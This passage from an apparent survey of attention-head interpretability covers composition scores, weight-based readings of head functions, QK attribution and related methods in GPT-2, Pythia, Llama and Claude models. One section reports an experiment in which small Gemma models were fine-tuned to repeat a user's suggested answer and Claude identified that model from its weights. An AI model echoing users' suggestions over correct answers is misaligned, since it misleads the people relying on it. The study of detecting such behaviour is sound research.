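Only the Pythia result clearly supports the circuit. Removing the previous-token heads nearly eliminated correct answers, as expected from the mechanism, but the models rarely answered correctly even with all heads intact. In OLMoE, removing random heads also caused most of the same drop in accuracy.

Heads that compose can also be several layers apart. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) adjusts the key-composition score to account for how the layers in between change an earlier head's output. In four models, the heads that the answers depend on generally aligned most strongly with heads several layers earlier. Experiments that replaced activations pointed to the same layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits weight matrices into smaller parts, describes a path through two attention layers in series, where information about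 a closing angle bracket helps form a later query.

The connections also vary with the text. Franco and colleagues found that on the Mary-and-John task, the circuit in GPT-2 Small depends strongly on the order of the names, which changes the signals that the same heads receive. When they repeated the task in four languages, the models reused many components but often passed language-specific signals between them. A composition score cannot capture these differences because it gives each pair of heads a single number for all texts.

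## Reading a head's function from its weights alone

A head's matrices are the same for every text, so they might be enough to predict what the head does without running the model. In the simplest transformers they nearly are. Elhage and colleagues studied models with one attention layer and no MLPs, in which every head reads the token embeddings directly and writes directly to the logits. Both matrices then expand into tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

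$$T = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}\; W_E^T\, W_{QK}\, W_E, \qquad M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E.$$

Each entry of $T$ is the attention score between a current token and an earlier source token. $M$, the table introduced earlier, gives a source token's effect on the logit of each possible next token. $T$ omits position, so heads that attend by position, such as those that attend to the previous token, need separate terms.

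### Rules in a one-layer model

We read a rule from the tables by picking a source token, then finding the current tokens with the highest scores in $T$ and the next tokens with the largest entries in $M$. Elhage and colleagues call the result, "source … current, next", a skip-trigram. One of their examples is "Israel … K, nes", which helps the model spell "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Another head helps with LaTeX, a typesetting language. If "lambda" appeared earlier, the head raises the logit of "lambda" after the dollar sign and backslash that introduce a symbol.

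Most of the heads use much of their capacity for copying, as the eigenvalue test also indicated. The scores in $T$ limit where they copy, because a source token receives attention mainly from current tokens it could plausibly follow.

The two tables cannot express every rule, however, which is why a head that promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The source token $s$ changes the logit of a next token $n$ at the current token $c$ by

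$$A(c, s)\; M(n, s),$$

where the attention weight $A$ does not depend on $n$, and $M$ does not depend on $c$. Suppose "keep" gets a weight of 0.8 from "in" and 0.4 from "at", and its entries in $M$ are 3 for "mind" and 2 for "bay". The head then has these effects:

| Current token | Change in "mind" | Change in "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| at | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Each row of the table is a multiple of the other, whatever numbers we choose. A table with zeros for the two wrong phrases does not have this property, so no single head can produce it. Softmax doesn't help, since it can make the weight on "keep" depend on the rest of the text but not on the next token.

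The direct path from the current token to the logits could lower the logit for "bay" after "in", but it would do so even in texts without "keep". Two heads can solve the problem if one attends to "keep" only from "in" and promotes "mind", and the other attends to it only from "at" and promotes "bay". Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much such errors hurt the model's performance.

Low rank forces further errors. A head the size of those in the smallest GPT-2 has 94,208 free parameters that affect $M$, after subtracting 4,096 arbitrary ones, while $M$ has about 2.5 billion entries. With about 27,000 entries per free parameter, some large entries are probably side effects of useful ones.

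Even in a one-layer model, a single head's tables can be misread. An entry may be zero only because another head already has the same effect, and scores in $T$ are not comparable between current tokens. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding the model to understanding a large database, where one knows what every entry means but cannot keep them all in mind.

### Successor heads and the first MLP layer

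In a deeper model, heads after the first layer read a residual stream that other layers have already changed. The largest early change often comes from the first MLP layer, and researchers can allow for it by passing each token's embedding through that layer alone:

$$M' = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

The corrected table can still be computed without running the model on any text, because $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$ depends only on the token. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found evidence that GPT-2 Small uses this output, rather than the original embedding, to represent the token. When they deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer, the model's average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, which may explain why it replaces the embedding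 so early.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, used the corrected table to look for heads that turn a token into the next one in a sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They tested numbers, number words, ordinals, days, months, letters and abbreviations. A head passes the test for "Monday" if $M'$ raises "Tuesday" more than any other day, and it counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The test is fairly lenient because "Tuesday" only has to beat the other days, not the whole vocabulary.

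The output-value map is linear, so one can also apply it to parts of a token's representation. Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, which splits each vector into a few features, and found ten features that correspond to the last digit of a number. The feature for 2 is present in "32", "second" and "February". Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head promote "eighth", as it would for "seventh".

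When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. They mostly failed when the new digit was smaller. The corrected table shows that the head promotes all later items in a sequence over earlier ones, and these edits failed because the digit features do not capture this bias.

To see what a successor head does on ordinary text, Gould and colleagues took the strongest one in Pythia-1.4B and replaced its direct contribution to the logits with an average. They ran the model on 128 random passages and recorded where the loss increased. Succession accounted for only 38% of the head's benefit, and 29% fit none of their categories. The rest came from copying, predicting later items in a sequence, and completing acronyms, such as "OSD" while attending to "Defense". The table had already shown signs of the preference for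 later items, but a test built from ordered sequences could not have revealed the acronym completion.

### MAPS

The successor test checks one kind of relation. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the approach to 20 relations with a method called MAPS. The relations include copying a name, giving a word's first letter, naming a country's capital, forming a past tense and translating into Spanish. For a relation $R$ with a list $D_R$ of token pairs $(s, t)$, a head's score is

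$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[\,t \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of column } s\,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the column for "France" has "Paris" near the top, and the same is true for 30 of 40 countries, the head scores 0.75. For most relations, $k$ is 10, or 25 in the Llama models, whose larger vocabulary has more versions of each word. Looking at the most negative entries instead gives a score for suppressing the answer.

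Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 0.15. Random matrices with the same mean and spread as the trained ones almost never reach this threshold, even though it looks low. None did in five of the six models. In the sixth, GPT-2 XL, five random matrices reached it, compared with 250 trained heads.

They then compared the scores with what the heads did on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". At the last word, they projected each head's output onto the vocabulary and checked whether the right answer, here "London", was among the top tokens. They did this once with the head's attention forced onto the word itself and once with its normal attention. The table gives correlations across all heads of Llama-3.1 8B, along with the highest score of any head.

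| Relation | Attention only to the word | Normal attention | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Word to first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Country to language | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

With attention forced onto the word, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for 16 of the 19 relations tested in this model. The head's output is then $W_{OV}$ times the word's actual residual vector, so this comparison mainly tests whether the corrected embedding is a good substitute for that vector, which it usually is. The comparison with normal attention also tests whether the head attends to the word, which the scores are not meant to predict. For last letters, this second source of error lowers the correlation from 0.67 to 0.36. Some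 other values are low because there was little to predict, as no head scored above 0.10 for "work to location" (such as "chef" to "kitchen").

The drops were often larger in older models. For copying, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.45 in Pythia 6.9B and from 0.95 to 0.65 in GPT-2 XL. Even a high correlation does not mean that the score accurately measures the strength of a head's effect. Only five heads in Llama-3.1 8B pass the threshold for capitals, so a high correlation may arise mostly because the score separates a few active heads from about a thousand inactive ones.

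The scores also correlated with the heads' outputs on words that the model splits into several tokens, which have no column of their own. For 11 relations in three models, Elhelo and Geva scored the heads on single-token words and measured their outputs on multi-token ones. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was at most 0.05 below the one for single-token words.

### Removing the heads that MAPS finds

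A head could produce the right answer without the model needing it. To test this, Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position of a prompt. They compared the result with removing the same number of random heads, and also checked performance on tasks that involve other relations. These are some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B:

| Task | All heads | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after |
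|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |

Removing 75 heads eliminated every correct answer about capitals but left performance on the other tasks intact, which is strong evidence that the scores identify heads necessary for the task. Removing the heads for comparatives also considerably reduced performance on other tasks, so those heads are less specific. The random heads are an imperfect comparison because they came from the whole model, while the relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers. The results on other tasks partly make up for this.

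In Llama-3.1 70B, many effects were much smaller. Removing 118 heads for capitals lowered accuracy on that relation from 0.84 to 0.29, but removing 133 heads for languages lowered accuracy on languages only from 0.96 to 0.90, and removing 154 for pronouns left accuracy on pronouns unchanged. The larger model may have other components that can perform the same function, or MAPS may miss some of the heads that matter. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

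MAPS can also start from a head instead of a relation. Elhelo and Geva found the 30 tokens whose embeddings a head's output-value map lengthens most, listed the five strongest outputs for each, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It found one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One Pythia head maps "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade", and a GPT-2 XL head connects terms from science fiction. Human judges agreed with GPT-4o 80% of the time on whether there was a pattern, and most of its errors were patterns the judges could not see. The descriptions cover only these token lists, and the judges did not check them against the heads' behaviour on text.

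### Copy suppression

MAPS covers only the output-value map. McDougall and colleagues tested both the query-key and output-value matrices of head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (counting from zero). This head mainly prevents naive copying. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

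According to the corrected table $M'$ for the output-value map, 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary are among the ten that the head suppresses most when it attends to them. On web text, the figure was 78.2% across all cases where the head gave a token more than a tenth of its attention, so the reading from the weights holds up well on real text. The tokens that the head suppresses least are mostly function words such as "of" and "the".

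The query-key form needs a different table, since the head responds to a predicted token rather than the current one. A predicted token shows up in the residual stream as a component along its unembedding vector, the row of $W_U$ that produces its logit. McDougall and colleagues therefore used unembedding vectors as queries and corrected embeddings as keys:

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

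For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the predicted token scored higher with itself than with any other token. Because GPT-2's embedding and unembedding vectors are the same, the head might simply match similar vectors. A test of this possibility used corrected embeddings for the queries too, and the match was much weaker.

They next measured how much of the head's direct effect on the predictions copy suppression explains. From each vector the head moves, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token. They also kept vectors only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next, and replaced the rest with averages. The share explained is

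$$1 - \frac{D_\text{kept}}{D_\text{removed}},$$

where $D$ measures how far the predicted probabilities move from the original (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and $D_\text{removed}$ is the change when the head's whole output is averaged away. The result was 76.9%. The restriction on the vectors' content alone preserved 81.1% of the effect, and the restriction on positions alone preserved 95.2%.

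Calculating this share requires running the model on each text, because it uses the head's real attention weights and the model's own running predictions. The share therefore can't be predicted from the model's weights alone. McDougall and colleagues also tried a stricter version that recomputed each attention score using only the part of the query along the key token's unembedding vector. With the output-value side unchanged, this version recovered only 25% of the effect. The share rose to 61% when they included related tokens and fitted two correction numbers for every token in the vocabulary, but that method no longer relies on the weights alone.

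The query-key table looked better than the output-value table in the static test but predicted less on real text. The test measures only whether a predicted token beats every other token when nothing else is in the query, whereas much of the relevant information in a real query lies outside the predicted token's direction. On the Mary-and-John task, the part of the query perpendicular to the name's unembedding vector mattered slightly more than the part along it. The keys were also imperfect. In cases where the head was most useful, replacing a key's input with its corrected embedding typically lowered the attention weight by 0.09, and the average weight was only 0.21.

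The 76.9% figure also depends on the measure. Copy suppression accounts for only 45% of the head's effect when measured by the absolute change in loss on each token. Each restriction alone also preserved more than half the effect of many other late heads, though the full combination preserved the most for this head. The simple description also misses related words. When the attended token ranked second to tenth among the most suppressed tokens, the top one was usually a variant of it, such as "prison" for "prisons".

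### Why readings from weights fail

One cause of failure is that the tables assume the wrong inputs and outputs. The corrected embedding omits anything that a token's vector has gained from other positions or from MLP layers after the first. The correction does not always help, since Elhelo and Geva got better results for Llama-3.1 70B without it. For heads in the first layer, which come before any MLP, the raw embeddings are the right input. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* uses this to study from weights how early attention joins pieces of words.

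An early head's output may feed into later heads rather than directly affect the logits. In the earlier construction of an induction head, the previous-token head copied a token's identity into a block that the unembedding does not read, so that head's table $M$ would contain only zeros, even though the circuit depends on the head. This may be why GPT-4o found patterns in only 20–60% of heads in the early layers, compared with 60–96% in the middle and upper layers.

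Checking a head against a list of relations can also miss some of its functions, because heads often have several. Elhelo and Geva found additional functions in every previously identified head they examined. Position-based heads can also have more than one function. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a head that gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so a correct description of that behaviour would still leave much of the head unexplained.

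Finally, a head may be able to do something it rarely does, because its output-value map acts only on the tokens the head attends to. In GPT-2 Small, MAPS found all the main heads that copy or suppress names in the Mary-and-John circuit, and 21 other heads that could copy names. One of these, head 11 in layer 8, scored 0.88. When the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, it promoted the name in only 23% of cases. When the prompt included examples of names being repeated, it did so in 92%. The output-value map was the same in both cases, so the score alone could not predict which prompt would make the head copy.

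### A language model as the reader

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, tested whether a language model can work out what attention heads do from their weights without being told how. He trained three small character-level transformers with 24 heads each, on Python code, romanised Japanese and English. The language model, Claude Opus 5.5, could do calculations on the transformers' matrices in Python but could not run the transformers. Kundu removed the embedding and unembedding, so Claude could not build token tables and could only study individual heads and how they compose.

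Kundu measured the induction heads separately by running the full models on repeated random characters. Each model had one head above his threshold, and Claude named it in all 15 runs. In every run, all the heads Claude named scored higher than those it did not. But for the Python and English models, it also named heads that scored well below the threshold. It never found the strongest previous-token head in the Python model, because it assumed that such heads must be in the first layer. Claude used essentially the method of Elhage and colleagues, comparing composition scores against random matrices.

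Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs when asked what language each model was trained on. The weights were enough for Claude to identify an attention circuit, but not the text that the circuit processed.

In another experiment, Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of Gemma 3 270M models on the same questions, each with an answer suggested by the user. One model in each pair learned to give the correct answer and the other to repeat the suggestion. Claude now had the embedding and vocabulary as well. It built output-value tables, looked for heads that copy answer labels such as "A" or "B", and picked the right model in all six attempts. However, guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight. The copying behavior was also unusually easy to detect in such tables, because the second model only had to copy a label.

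Claude was less successful at finding where the copying happened. It named heads in layers 16 and 17 from the weights. On 200 new prompts, those heads gave the user's suggestion only about 0.08 of their attention, too little to pass the test Kundu had set in advance. When Claude could also see attention patterns on prompts it wrote itself, it named heads in layers 11 and 12, and these passed in all six attempts. Kundu did not remove any of the heads, so the ones named from weights may still contribute to the copying.

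## Explaining attention scores by pairs of features

By the middle layers, the residual stream at a word contains a lot of information that tables of tokens leave out. A head may attend to a name because it belongs to an aunt, or to an answer because it is correct. To explain such a head, we need to know which features are present at the query and key positions in a particular text. Kamath and colleagues find these features with sparse autoencoders, then calculate how much each pair of features contributes to an attention score.

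### Multiplying out the score

Let $f_a$ be the direction of feature $a$ and $z_a(i)$ its activation at position $i$, which is zero for most features. Then

$$x_i = \sum_a z_a(i)\, f_a + b + e_i,$$

where $b$ is a bias that is the same at every position and $e_i$ is the error, the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Substituting this into the query-key form gives

$$\begin{aligned}\sqrt{d_\text{head}}\; s_{ij} = \;&\sum_a \sum_c z_a(i)\, z_c(j)\; f_a^T W_{QK} f_c \;+\; \sum_a z_a(i)\, f_a^T W_{QK}\,(b + e_j) \\ &+\; \sum_c z_c(j)\,(b + e_i)^T W_{QK} f_c \;+\; (b + e_i)^T W_{QK}\,(b + e_j).\end{aligned}$$

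The terms add up exactly to the score. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution. They sort the terms by size and show each one with a description of its two features. If 100 features are active at each position, adding the bias and the error gives 102 components on each side, so there are 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out a similar sum without the error term and stresses that the factor $f_a^T W_{QK} f_c$ depends only on the weights. We can therefore calculate in advance which pairs of features would raise a head's scores, but not which pairs will occur in a text. The earlier qualifications about layer normalisation and rotary embeddings apply here too.

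Suppose a head at the word "Aunt" can attend to two earlier names, "Sally" and "Tom". The query has a "title" feature with activation 2. Both names have a "first name" feature with activation 1, and "Sally" also has an "aunt or uncle" feature with activation 1.5. When feature activations are 1, pairing "title" with "first name" adds 2 to the score, pairing "title" with "aunt or uncle" adds 1, and pairing the query's bias with "first name" adds 0.5. All other terms are zero.

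| Term | "Sally" | "Tom" |
|---|---|---|
| Title and first name | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 |
| Title and aunt or uncle | 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3 | 0 |
| Bias and first name | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | 7.5 | 4.5 |

With only these two keys, softmax gives "Sally" a weight of 0.95. The first-name term is the largest in the score for "Sally", but "Tom" has the same term, so the higher weight on "Sally" comes entirely from the "aunt or uncle" feature.

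### Which heads to explain

A large model has too many heads to explain every attention score, so Kamath and colleagues start from an attribution graph and look for the heads responsible for its connections. This is difficult in the graphs described earlier because two connected features may be many layers apart, with a vast number of routes through heads between them.

They avoid the problem by placing features in the residual stream at every layer and connecting only features in neighbouring layers, so that no route passes through more than one head. If a source feature $s$ at position $j$ has activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ has activation $a_t$ and direction $v_t$, head $h$ contributes

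$$a_s\, a_t\; A^h_{ij}\; v_t^T\, W_{OV}^h\, v_s$$

to the connection. They call this the head loading. The attention weight is only one of its factors, so a head that attends weakly can still have the largest loading.

The disadvantage is that connections through MLP layers are no longer linear, whereas they are linear when a transcoder replaces those layers. Kamath and colleagues warn that the resulting graphs may apply only to one prompt or be hard to interpret. They had also tried two methods that put features in the attention layers' outputs, but errors accumulated across layers until they dominated the attributions.

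### Case studies in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph with frozen attention did not show why the final "Aunt" attended to "Sally". According to the attributions, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. This fits the earlier intervention, in which removing the "aunt or uncle" features from the keys stopped the model from answering "Sally".

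"Sally" has such a feature only because other heads moved information there from the first "Aunt". Those heads' scores come mainly from "first name" features at the query and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the key. The two groups of heads work together like the previous-token head and induction head in the earlier construction, except that they match kinds of words as well as exact tokens. Kamath and colleagues left out the role of position, which should matter when a text contains several names with titles.

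One pair of features is not always enough to explain an attention score. When a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reaches "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the query interacts with a "token after Mary" feature at the key, and "aunt or uncle" features at both positions interact with each other. The cross terms between these two pairs are weak, so a single query direction paired with a single key direction could not describe the head.

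In another case, the model completes the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". Suppressing "opposite" features in the queries of the relevant heads made this answer much less likely, and the model began to predict synonyms of "small" instead. Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

For the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attend to the option that has "correct answer" features. Part of the score comes from a query feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Another part comes from the query's bias, which makes the heads favour correct answers in any text. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features at option B and adding them to option A or C. They report that the effects on the model's answer supported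 it. They could not fully trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because autoencoder errors obscured the inputs from other words.

*"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that such features cannot be the main mechanism in general. If the options come before the question, a model that processes text from left to right cannot have computed which option is correct when it processes them. In Llama 3 models, a similar mechanism seems to operate in both orders, judging by the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer. This objection is a good reason not to generalise from the attribution for this one prompt. It does not refute that attribution, because these heads are only part of the circuit and Claude may work differently.

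Kamath and colleagues found that when a model is asked whether a banana is yellow, two groups of heads check directly whether the colour and the fruit fit together. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated colour. A yellow feature at the query and a banana feature at the key raise the scores of "concordance heads" and lower those of "discordance heads". A red feature at the query has the opposite effects. The two groups write different features, which lead to "Yes" or "No".

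To test this, they added a red feature to the queries of these heads and suppressed a yellow one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of just one such head also changed the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" required stronger interventions, perhaps because several heads each check a different aspect of a statement and the model answers "Yes" only if every check passes.

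The concordance heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The query contains a feature for numbers that are 5 apart, and this feature raises the heads' scores at "5" and lowers them at "6". Kamath and colleagues again saw no clear evidence that the model first calculates the sum.

These interventions are stronger evidence than the lists of terms because they change features in the running model, with softmax still applied. But the evidence for each mechanism comes from only one or a few prompts, and Kamath and colleagues describe the cases as first attempts. They did not measure how often the largest terms correctly predict the effect of an intervention.

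### The step from scores to weights

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that QK attribution does not directly explain the attention pattern, which also depends on the competing keys. They note that the method can calculate the terms at every position, including the negative ones, so the information about competing keys is available, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. They still consider explanations of scores useful in themselves.

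The banana case supports this reply, because explaining the scores led to a successful intervention. But some behaviour would be hard to find by examining one pair of positions at a time. Suppose a head should attend to a key of type A if there is one, otherwise to a key of type B, and to a sink if neither is present. Scores of 8 for A, 3 for B and 0 for the sink are enough to produce this behaviour. B receives a weight of 0.95 when A is absent and 0.007 when A is present, although B's score and the terms that make it up are the same in both cases.

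One could instead judge pairs of features by their effect on the attention pattern. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* trains a mask that removes pairs of query and key features that are not needed to reconstruct the pattern. This should remove pairs whose contribution to the scores is large but cancelled by softmax. But the mask keeps pairs that are useful across many texts, so it cannot identify the decisive competitor in a particular text.

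### Contrastive covariance

QK attribution depends on the features that an autoencoder happened to learn. Lee and colleagues need no trained features, but they have to choose in advance which feature to look for. They compare each query with two keys, one that matches it in the chosen feature and one that does not. Over many such comparisons, they calculate

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^T \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^T \mid \text{mismatch}\big],$$

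where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. Each $q\,k^T$ is a matrix that contains the product of every query coordinate with every key coordinate. If the two keys are alike in all other respects, the subtraction leaves only the effect of the chosen feature. The diagonal entries of $\Delta C$ add up to the average amount by which a match raises the dot product of query and key.

Suppose queries and keys have two coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1, and the chosen feature is the first coordinate. The product of the first coordinates is always 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. All other products average zero, so

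$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank 1, so the feature takes up one dimension. The matrix's singular vectors give the feature's direction among the queries and among the keys, which is (1, 0) for both in this example. A feature with more dimensions gives a matrix of higher rank.

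Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single heads they trained. Each head received 16 vectors, each encoding two hidden variables and a label. The query encoded the variables of one target vector in a different way, and the head had to find that vector and output its label. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for both variables as long as the head had more dimensions than the two variables combined.

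They then swapped two keys' coordinates within the recovered subspaces. In the example they report, this moved all the attention from the original vector to another, while swapping coordinates within random subspaces of the same size moved much less.

When the head had too few dimensions, it stored both variables in shared dimensions, which is called superposition, and the method recovered the wrong ranks. Even with enough dimensions, a head often split a variable into independent parts, so the feature a researcher chooses may not be the unit the head uses.

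Lee and colleagues studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that attend to all items of a requested category in a list, such as fruits or vehicles. For each of five categories, $\Delta C$ had rank 1. The low rank is not very informative, because the prompts for one category all contain nearly the same request. When the query hardly varies, $\Delta C$ is close to a single query vector times the difference between two average keys, which always has rank 1. The intervention provides better evidence, because exchanging coordinates in the five-dimensional space shifted attention from one category to another far more than doing so in a random space of the same size. Some attention did not shift, so the heads must also use features that the method did not capture.

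Another experiment used prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and then ask where one is. Earlier research had found that a model can locate the box by the object's place in the list or by its identity. Lee and colleagues found a subspace for each mechanism in heads that attend to the correct box. List order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Changing either subspace moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. The test prompts asked about objects that had not been queried when the researchers calculated the order subspace, so this subspace is unlikely to have merely encoded one object.

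The subspaces also divide the score itself. Lee and colleagues split each query into the part in the order subspace, the part in the identity subspace and the remainder. The three resulting scores add up to the original:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_\text{order}^T k_j}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}} + \frac{q_\text{identity}^T k_j}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}} + \frac{q_\text{rest}^T k_j}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}.$$

The last term is the part of the score that the two features don't explain, similar to the error terms in QK attribution. But if the two subspaces overlap, the shares depend on which one the analyst removes first.

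### Testing the readings with HeadVis

A list of feature pairs for one prompt may not describe what a head does on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows a head's attention across many texts and calculates feature attributions for any two positions. The paper applies the tool to several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with mixed results.

The clearest case was an induction head that matches rhymes. At "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream". A query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacted with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The output-value side copied whatever the head attended to, as in an ordinary induction head, so the looser matching came entirely from the attention scores.

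Another head tended to attend to items that did not belong with the others. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in the same country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other cities, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

The head's queries and keys explain the result. After subtracting averages, Luger and colleagues compared each country's query with the keys for cities. The cosine similarity averaged −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities in other countries. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the query and key weights reverse its sign.

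This example also shows why competition matters. The country-specific part of the score is close to zero for the foreign city, which gets the most attention because the other four scores are negative. For instance, if the foreign city scores 0 and the others −2, softmax gives it 0.65 and each of the others 0.09. An attribution for the foreign city alone would show almost nothing, because the explanation is in the terms for the other four cities.

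On ordinary text, the same head was much harder to understand. Some of its strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others contained places that all belonged together. In one text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended to the unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. The largest term in the attention score paired an Ivory Coast feature at the query with a Zambian feature at the key. An earlier head had written the Zambian feature at "a" after attending to the name of a Zambian charity, so the later head was responding to information that a reader could not see in the word "a" itself.

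When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. The drop for Zambia fits the idea that the head suppresses things that belong together. But the gap between 0.27 and 0.87 suggests that something else about "Ivory Coast" also raised the score. They conclude that they have found only part of what the head does, even for places.

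### Heads with several functions

One early-layer head was already known to help measure the width of a line of text by attending from each line break to the previous one. HeadVis revealed two other functions. The model splits the years 1000 to 1999 into a "1" and a three-digit token, and the head attends from the three digits to the "1". It also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

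Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to check whether the three functions also differ inside the head. The head's queries formed a separate cluster for each function, and so did its keys and outputs. The functions are therefore fairly likely to be distinct, though confirming this would require splitting the head into three working parts.

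Even the simplest function had a limit that neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had indicated. Attributions for individual years paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggested a rule that applies to every year up to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attributions correctly identified what contributed to each score they were used on, but a few correct cases are not enough to infer where the rule stops.

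An attention head can combine unrelated functions more easily than an MLP neuron can. A neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its different meanings apart. A head's output-value map has many dimensions, so the head can write the results of different functions in different directions. A single head may therefore have several correct descriptions, even if no other head is involved in those functions.

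The head that selects multiple-choice answers may be an opposite case. It also responds to the sentiment of a text and to who is speaking in a dialogue, and its queries and keys form one continuous cloud. Different features are active in each situation, but each time the head seems to find the content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it. Features for different kinds of relevant content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single function with many dimensions, but they could not describe that function precisely enough to test it.

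### Replacing heads with smaller units

If one head can have several functions, and one function can be spread over several heads, the head may be the wrong unit to explain. Researchers call this arrangement attention superposition. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for it with 100,000 features, each of which moved one direction using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Restricting every feature to a single head required two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This supports attention superposition, but the method cannot explain the attention patterns because it takes them from the original model.

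Jermyn and colleagues also tried to rebuild the attention patterns from features that each multiply one query direction by one key direction. They could not reproduce the patterns faithfully with few active features. About a thousand features for induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features did not help. They suspect that simple pairs of directions are not enough, although they could not rule out a problem with their training method.

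He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, simplify only the output-value side. Their replacement for an attention layer, called Lorsa, consists of thousands of small heads. Each reads one direction, writes one direction and has the activation

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where the value $v_j$ is a single number. At each position, only the heads with the largest activations contribute to the output. The scoring side keeps its full dimension because reducing it made the results much worse, and groups of small heads share their query and key weights to save parameters.

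| Per attention layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate query-key forms in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
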